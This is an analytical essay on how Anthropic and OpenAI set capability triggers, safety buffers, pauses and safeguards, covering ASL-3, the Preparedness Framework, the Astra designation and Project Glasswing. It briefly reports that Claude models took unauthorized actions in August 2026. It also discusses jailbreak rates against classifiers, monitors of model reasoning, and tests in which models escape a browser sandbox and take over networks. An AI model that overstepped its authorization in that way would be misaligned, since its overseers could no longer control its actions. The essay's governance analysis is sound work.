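Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts both raw computing power and improvements in training methods. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The safety buffer was a factor of six, so the alert should come at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert level in one test and its effective compute grows fourfold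 before the next. It is then at two-thirds of the dangerous level, which it would reach after growing another 1.5 times. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would take about two months, which is not much time to build defences against determined attackers.

Anthropic's promise to pause made up for this short margin. If a model's abilities outran its safeguards, the company would stop training more powerful models until the safeguards had caught up. The buffer therefore had to cover only the gap between tests. In the earlier example, a developer that really will stop can treat the building time b as zero, so with a four-month doubling time it can set its alert at about 24 hours instead of 12. But if it sets the higher alert and then breaks its promise by continuing to train, it has no buffer to cover the time it needs to build safeguards.

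### ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold concerned helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one trial, participants who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% on average with Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet, both with wide margins of error. Anthropic called its decision precautionary and provisional, and kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

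The deployment safeguards were narrowly aimed at preventing help with such weapons. Separate AI models called constitutional classifiers checked users' requests and Claude's answers as they appeared, and blocked any such help. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and monitored for new jailbreaks. It put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and limits on the flow of data out of Anthropic's systems would make the theft of such large files slower and easier to notice.

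Anthropic could activate these safeguards on the day of release because it had started work on them much earlier. Its researchers had published results from a version of the filters in January 2025. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Developers rarely publish how much computing power a safeguard uses, and a plan that budgets only for building one will omit the computing power needed to run it.

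The trigger worked well here because Anthropic acted without waiting to be certain that Opus 4 was dangerous. If the policy had required proof, staff could have argued over the trial's small samples while customers used an unprotected model. The main drawbacks of acting early were the computing power used and some blocked harmless requests, which are minor compared with the harm the safeguards were meant to prevent. Nobody knows whether the safeguards actually prevented an attack.

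Anthropic weakened the security half of the commitment about a week before the release, when it amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, since such people are very hard to stop, but a commitment binds a company only loosely if the company can narrow it just before it applies. The alert also had no end date. Anthropic left open a return to ASL-2 if further tests allowed it, but kept the ASL-3 safeguards for its later flagship models.

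### Outside grades

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades companies' risk management against practice in other safety-critical industries. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35% and Google DeepMind 20%, and rated no company better than "weak". *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed version of the method and scores twelve companies on 65 criteria, covering how they identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the process. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specified the capability at which they would pause development.

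The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, has outside experts grade AI companies on 35 indicators that cover conduct as well as written policies. In December 2025, Anthropic received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

Anthropic scored higher in both exercises, but the scores depend on what companies publish and on the graders' views of good practice. A company could raise its score by describing its safeguards more fully without improving them. The scores also predate the current versions of both frameworks, and the next version of Anthropic's removed the promise that such graders most wanted to see.

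### Anthropic withdraws the pledge

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed the requirement to pause (Firstpost, 2026). Anthropic no longer commits to holding back when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on the dangers its models pose, and has said it will seek outside review of those reports under certain conditions.

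Competition was one of Anthropic's main reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would help nobody while rivals continued. He argued, in effect, that if the most careful developer stops, less careful ones decide what the most capable models look like. Anthropic also said it had expected tests to show fairly clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, but with models such as Opus 4, nobody could prove or rule out the danger. Karnofsky's concern about security against state-backed thieves was a further reason.

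Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told *TIME* that he found the change understandable but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. His objection is stronger than the complaint that Anthropic broke its word, because Anthropic can describe a danger accurately in a Risk Report and still be free to decide that it is acceptable.

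The competitive argument is a good reason not to stop for years while others continue, but a much weaker reason not to delay for several weeks to finish a particular safeguard. Without a pause to rely on, Anthropic again has to allow for the time it takes to build safeguards. In the example with a four-month doubling time, it would have to lower the alert from about 24 hours back to 12, or build more of its safeguards in advance.

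### The delay of November 2026

Nine months later Anthropic delayed a large training run anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and described Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following them voluntarily. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. But he wants the industry to slow down enough to take precautions.

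Anthropic's main measure was to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had also held back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited internal use of one model until staff had tested it further.

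The second measure is an experimental 14-day wait after training a new frontier model. During this time, Anthropic will not use the model for research intended to make later models more capable, although safety and security work may continue. Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors, which then do the same. He recommends a legally required initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) notes that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

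No trigger set off the delay. Amodei said that it did not follow a safety incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred, and that Anthropic acted to hold itself to a higher standard. The company had in effect given its safety staff more time and people without waiting for an alarm, which is the right course under the buffer calculation when safeguards take months to build. But because no rule required the delay, nobody can count on another. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made this point about the previous summer's pauses, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just case-by-case decisions.

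The rule for ending the delay is also vague. Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had been more definite in August, after Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet specific security criteria before returning to its old job. Criteria like these give staff a clear goal and make it harder for managers to call them back early.

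Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify even the dates, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The delay was also not entirely new, since the company had told investors in a stock-market filing of 26 October that it had postponed a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, which is decent evidence that Anthropic did reschedule something.

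It is less clear how far the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research and smaller experiments continue during the delay, and Amodei acknowledges that they will recover some of the lost time, "but far from all". Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants AI research paused as soon as possible, and such models depend heavily on their assumptions. Even so, his estimate shows why the length of a delay to one training run is a poor measure of its effect.

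The same model gives more favorable results for the waiting period. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait while AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work.

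Those few days matter less if the staff used the six weeks well. Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but fixing them makes the weights harder to steal whether or not the next model is dangerous. The waiting period depends more on trust, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as research that makes models more capable, and the two often overlap. Evaluators inside the company could check which jobs used a new model. Anthropic has promised them access like that of employees, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Zvi, 2026) finds that AI companies have so far given such evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

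## OpenAI: acting on its own forecasts in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI has relied more on forecasts than Google DeepMind, which gets its early warning from a test score set below the dangerous level. Twice in 2025, OpenAI announced that its coming models might reach a dangerous level of ability, first in biology and then in cybersecurity, and it began preparing before any test had shown that they had reached it. Within two months of each announcement, OpenAI was treating a new model as though it had reached that level.

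### High and Critical capability

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, staff graded models from low to critical risk. The company could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or below. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaces these grades with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could widen existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

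| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
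| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI cannot release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must protect the model against theft during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In April 2025 the company had not worked out what those safeguards would be. It promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified them, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

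A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. This assigns authority more clearly than Google's framework does, but the people who make the final decision are also responsible for launching products.

The group starts from automated tests with preset scores. A model that reaches one may already have crossed the capability threshold, so the scores do not provide a safety buffer like Google's. For earlier warning, OpenAI relies on forecasts. It promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and to add protections during development if it forecasts that a model will become Critical. OpenAI gives no probability or time period for either trigger, so an outsider cannot tell when it has been met.

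The required response is also loosely defined. ailabwatch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be the right standard for any dangerous model, so it doesn't specify how good the safeguards for a High model have to be. The objection is fair, because although OpenAI requires its staff to choose a measure of effectiveness and a pass mark for each safeguard, it can set these separately for each release.

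### Biology: a month's notice

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) still rated the company's research tool a medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced that the company expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. The company considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

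OpenAI listed preparations it had already begun. It was training models to refuse openly harmful requests and to answer ambiguous ones, such as questions about virology experiments, without laboratory instructions that a novice could follow. Automated monitors blocked suspicious answers and referred some cases to human reviewers. OpenAI also hired people to attack its defences. It found that few people skilled at breaking AI safeguards knew enough biology to judge whether an answer was dangerous, and that most biologists weren't skilled at breaking safeguards, so it paired the two groups. To protect the model weights, it limited access, controlled the data leaving its systems and watched for disloyal insiders.

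An OpenAI official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) said the safeguards had to reach "near perfection", with human reviewers catching whatever the automated systems missed before it caused harm.

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run commands on a computer, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* reported no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) still thought that releasing the model without extensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI took the same precaution in August with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

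The 29 days between the forecast and the designation were too few for any company to design, build and test such a system. OpenAI had started earlier, installing early versions of the safeguards in models below the High level, such as o3, and using them to fix problems in its procedures for human review. Most of the real lead time therefore came before the public announcement. Outsiders, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, could do little in 29 days. OpenAI did plan a biodefence summit for July and access to more helpful models for vetted institutions. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how the company later began sponsoring access to a biology model for developers of pandemic defences.

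OpenAI made both the June forecast and the High designation that followed, and it made the designation without proof that the capability had arrived. The designation therefore doesn't show that the forecast was correct. The 29 days measure how soon the company decided to take precautions, which may have been before or after the model became dangerous.

### What the laboratory trial can settle

The best evidence on whether models of that period helped novices comes from a randomised trial that Hong and co-authors published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some participants could use language models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed the core series of tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

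The trial was too small to establish that OpenAI raised a false alarm. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages amount to roughly four successes with the models and five without, so two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong's had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

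The researchers also pooled the separate tasks, which gave them more successes to analyse. They estimated that the models made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a reduction in success of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The team had not planned this analysis before the trial, which is a further reason not to treat the 1.4 as proof that OpenAI was right.

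The trial's baseline also differs from OpenAI's. The trial measured what language models added to the internet resources of the time, whereas OpenAI defines High by the help a model gives compared with the tools available in 2021. Better online resources since 2021 would make the trial's control group stronger than OpenAI's baseline. On the other hand, success at harmless tasks does not show that someone could obtain dangerous materials, avoid detection and carry out an attack.

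OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold. Even if it had had Hong's results in July 2025, it could not have ruled this out, so the same trigger would have applied. Whether the precaution was worthwhile depends on the chance of severe harm and on how well the safeguards worked, and the trial measured neither. Some of the burden fell on legitimate biologists, because OpenAI deliberately made its models less forthcoming with the general public.

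OpenAI could not sensibly have waited for this kind of evidence. The trial's results came out seven months after ChatGPT agent, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5 and several later models. Laboratory trials can help a company decide whether to keep or drop a precaution, but only if it has said what result would change its mind. OpenAI has not said publicly what result would end its precautions in biology. It assesses each new model separately, and its framework allows weaker safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. In that case OpenAI must announce the change, show that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

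### Cybersecurity: from forecast to High

The cybersecurity forecast followed a sharp rise in scores on capture-the-flag challenges, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. On 10 December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced that the company would plan and test as though each new model could reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was particularly concerned about models working on their own for longer, which could let them keep trying different ways into a system.

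Assuming that every new model might reach High was a better basis for planning than the biology forecast. A prediction that some coming model will reach High leaves staff to argue over which one. Under the broader assumption, they have to prepare for each release, and anyone who wants lighter safeguards has to show that the model falls short. The scores were a poor guide to timing. At the same pace they would have reached 100% within about two months, and OpenAI still would not have known from them whether a model could break into a well-defended company.

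In December, OpenAI promised stronger monitoring, outside attempts to break its safeguards, an advisory council of security specialists, and a programme of wider access for defenders. It did not restrict any existing model. The OECD's incident monitor classed the announcement as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm had happened yet (OECD, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models*, 2025). A government that responded only to incidents would have had no reason to act on it.

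On 5 February 2026, 57 days after the forecast, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The High level required safeguards, but OpenAI could release the model once it considered them sufficient. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used automated filters and investigated suspicious accounts. It strengthened these measures with each launch over the following months.

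### From High to Critical in seven months

The next warning came from tests of an existing but unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, which showed large gains over a few days of evaluation in early August. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had remained at High.

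OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Testing had to run in isolated environments with limited access to networks and tools, and the company encrypted the weights more strongly. Automated monitors had to check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and testing had met the new standard, but a significant amount remained paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It had separately paused some training after the Hugging Face breach in July, which did not involve Astra.

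*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unreported flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer hosting it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

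This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for either High designation. It also came after the company had tightened its controls, which is the right order for a two-stage response. Staff restricted the model when they could no longer rule out the danger, then spent the next 25 days finding out whether the danger was real.

OpenAI had already restarted a large training run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a large improvement, but still far from the near perfection OpenAI had wanted in biology. Filters and monitoring had to stop the remaining 8.5%, and the September announcement gives no success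 rate for refusals, filters and monitoring combined.

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, says that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Under that practice, OpenAI would have had to halt Astra's development from 7 August until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. It stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI could answer that it had specified the safeguards by setting those controls, and that a complete halt would have prevented the tests that established what Astra could do.

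That answer is reasonable, but OpenAI wrote the standard after the model existed, applied it and judged that it had passed, all in less than a month. On 18 August the company was still planning the framework revision it had expected to make before any model became Critical. The 2023 and 2025 texts contained a trigger and a promise to stop, but staff had to work out the main response under pressure.

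The Critical designation came seven months after the first High one, which shows how early that work should have started. Suppose a developer needs nine months to specify, build and test safeguards for a Critical model. If it starts on the day it designates a model High, and a Critical designation follows seven months later, the safeguards will be two months late. They are needed even earlier than that, because they have to protect the model during development. By 7 August 2026, only six months after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical capability. To have safeguards ready by then, it would have had to begin a nine-month programme in early November 2025, before it had publicly forecast even a High model.

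The seven-month interval is a single observation, and it depends partly on how cautiously OpenAI classified its models. The true interval was shorter if GPT-5.3-Codex had not really reached High in February, and longer if an earlier model had reached it unnoticed. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology more than 13 months before Astra, the first model it designated Critical in any area. A developer that assumed seven months between levels would therefore have expected Critical in biology at least half a year too early.

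A developer can write the Critical standard long before a model reaches High, because the work takes a small team some weeks or months and remains useful even if the capability arrives late. Isolated computer systems and trained monitoring staff cost more and could wait until a model is designated High. OpenAI had already applied this reasoning to AI self-improvement in its 2025 framework. It said it would need to have made significant progress on its investments for the Critical level by the time a model reached High, but it set no such requirement for cybersecurity.

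The company has since added more points at which it can stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from training to internal use and from internal use to release, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company has held back. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding agreed capability limits. These limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

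### The promise of a fifth of its computing power

Preparation on this scale needs computing power as well as staff. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping human control over AI systems much more capable than people. It publicly pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

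Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. After Leike's departure, Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the company had much more to do. In August 2024 he wrote that OpenAI was committed to devoting at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company, and described this as the promise it had made in July 2023.

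The two promises differ in size and purpose. The 2023 pledge covered a fixed stock of computing power, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be 2% of the new total. Altman's wording appears to cover all of OpenAI's computing power, which would be a much larger amount. But it widens the purpose from one research problem to safety in general, which could include filters the company has to run anyway to sell its products.

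The four-year period made the original pledge hard to enforce even without the change in wording. OpenAI could give the team almost nothing in the first year and say the rest would come later. No published schedule showed how much the team should have received by May 2024, and no outside body had access to the records. The reporting is credible because it fits Leike's public complaint, but outsiders could not calculate the shortfall.

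The monitoring figures that OpenAI published in August 2026 show how much the definition matters. The company estimated that its new monitors used about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) that they checked. This figure is also 20%, but it covers the monitoring of certain work and includes no superalignment research. Under Altman's broader wording, OpenAI could count all of it.

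To make a promise of this kind checkable, a company needs to specify an amount in a fixed unit, such as hours on a stated type of chip, and a date by which it will supply each part. It also needs to define which work qualifies, so that it cannot meet a research pledge by relabelling its ordinary product filters as research. An outside auditor could compare the promise with the logs that already record who uses which chips, and publish the total without revealing what the researchers were working on.

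The researchers also need authority to use what the company has promised. The Superalignment team had to ask for computing power in competition with product staff, and after OpenAI dissolved the team, nobody had a clear claim to it. The flood protocol in Bangladesh avoids this problem by assigning the money to named measures in advance. A developer could reserve a block of chips for its safety researchers and require the board to approve and publicly report any decision to take them back.

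## Claude Mythos Preview: resources for defenders before general release

OpenAI had promised computing power to its own researchers, whereas Anthropic offered it to outsiders in April 2026. Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale and gave about 50 organisations credits to search software for security flaws with it. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting such flaws. The people defending the software had a head start until other developers matched the model, which Anthropic expected to happen before long.

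### The adaptation period

An adaptation period is the time defenders have to prepare after one developer first reaches a capability and before it becomes widely available. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls it an "adaptation buffer". She notes that although training the best models keeps getting more expensive, matching a fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Within a couple of years, work that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip. A government trying to keep a dangerous ability from criminals would therefore have to watch more people and machines every year. Toner expects such a regime to fail and to damage freedom, so she would use the delay to make society harder to harm.

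In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued more broadly for reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread, because controlling who builds and uses AI gets harder as the number of developers grows.

Toner suggests that defenders could get more time to prepare if developers delayed the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping their best models private, or if forecasters gave a clear warning earlier, so that defenders started work before the capability existed. Acting on such a warning amounts to using a forecast trigger. Much of the work doesn't require AI, such as teaching the operators of power and water systems what to expect and planning how to recover from a large attack. She doubts the approach would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly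 made publicly available models much better at hacking.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic explained its decision on its launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In a few weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

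The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided an outside check. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

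In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. With only ten attempts, that rise is weak evidence of improvement on its own. But the newer version also completed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that exercise before.

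These networks had no staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are good evidence that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly defended network once inside it. AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one.

Some specialists thought the alarm was overdone. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and calls the project "a fantastic PR move". Epoch AI, a research organisation, records the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. AISI's exercise partly supports the sceptics, since GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. That weakens the claim that Anthropic's model was unique, but it does little to show that the precaution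 was unnecessary. If two developers had the capability by spring, defenders had less time than if only one had.

Anthropic acted on the measured abilities of an existing model. But it named no threshold set in advance and announced its response only after seeing what the model could do, so Glasswing was mostly improvised. OpenAI did better in this one respect, because it promised defenders wider access before it treated any model as High in cybersecurity.

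### Credits, donations and conditions

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

| Announced in 2026 | Commitment | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| April | Up to $100 million in credits | Launch partners and the other organisations |
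| April | $2.5 million in cash | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security bodies |
| April | $1.5 million in cash | Apache Software Foundation |
| August | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help secure open-source software |

The Apache Software Foundation confirms the donation and says the money will help pay for build systems, servers and security processes. The credits are harder to value because "up to" sets no minimum, and because a credit costs Anthropic only the computing power behind it, not the list price. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

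Partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own systems and running test attacks on them. They were also to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45 days.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, it estimated that such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program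 to 150 more organizations* (2026).

### Many flaws found, few repaired

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update that shares the launch page's main title, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

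Mozilla's engineers were repairing their own product. Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, fared much worse. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and its counts of serious flaws fell at every stage.

| Open-source flaws rated high or critical, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
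| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include 175 that only the model had rated, because some maintainers asked for reports without waiting for a human check. Others asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic gave three reasons why the last figure was low: maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, some fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who fix them were already overloaded.

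By November, the 90 days had long passed for the flaws reported in May. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger of its findings in open-source software. He counted 37,966 findings on 2 November, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

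The usual comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is unfair to the maintainers, who had never heard of most of those findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counts 5,276 public entries after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. Maintainers had received all but 193 of these and had fixed about 4% of what they received. The true share is probably higher, because Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The ledger also leaves out partners' repairs to their own code. But even if it missed four in five fixes, the backlog would still be large.

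Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 and had published 34 by early November. Of those 34, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and he had not yet decided on the other nine. Curl is a single, closely inspected project, so it is a poor sample. But Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had agreed to take them in bulk, and every wrong one takes up a volunteer's time.

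Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which he takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But one would equally expect this if defenders had repaired the important flaws first, so it can't settle the argument.

There were too few people to fix the flaws. If a maintainer needs two working days to check each report, repair the flaw and release the fix, the 4,866 open reports would take one person about 44 years and cost roughly $9 million at $200,000 a year. Anthropic's cash donations in April were less than half that amount, and its credits were more than ten times that amount. More cash would have helped only slowly, because new programmers need time to learn a project's code, which is a reason to hire them before the flaws start to arrive. AISI already had evidence for hiring early. In February it had estimated internally that the length of cyber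 tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. A forecast trigger based on that trend could have released money for maintainers two months before Glasswing began.

Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool built on Anthropic's publicly available models, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

### How long defenders had

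The period ends, for practical purposes, when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. A second company can match the first without ending the period, as long as it also controls access.

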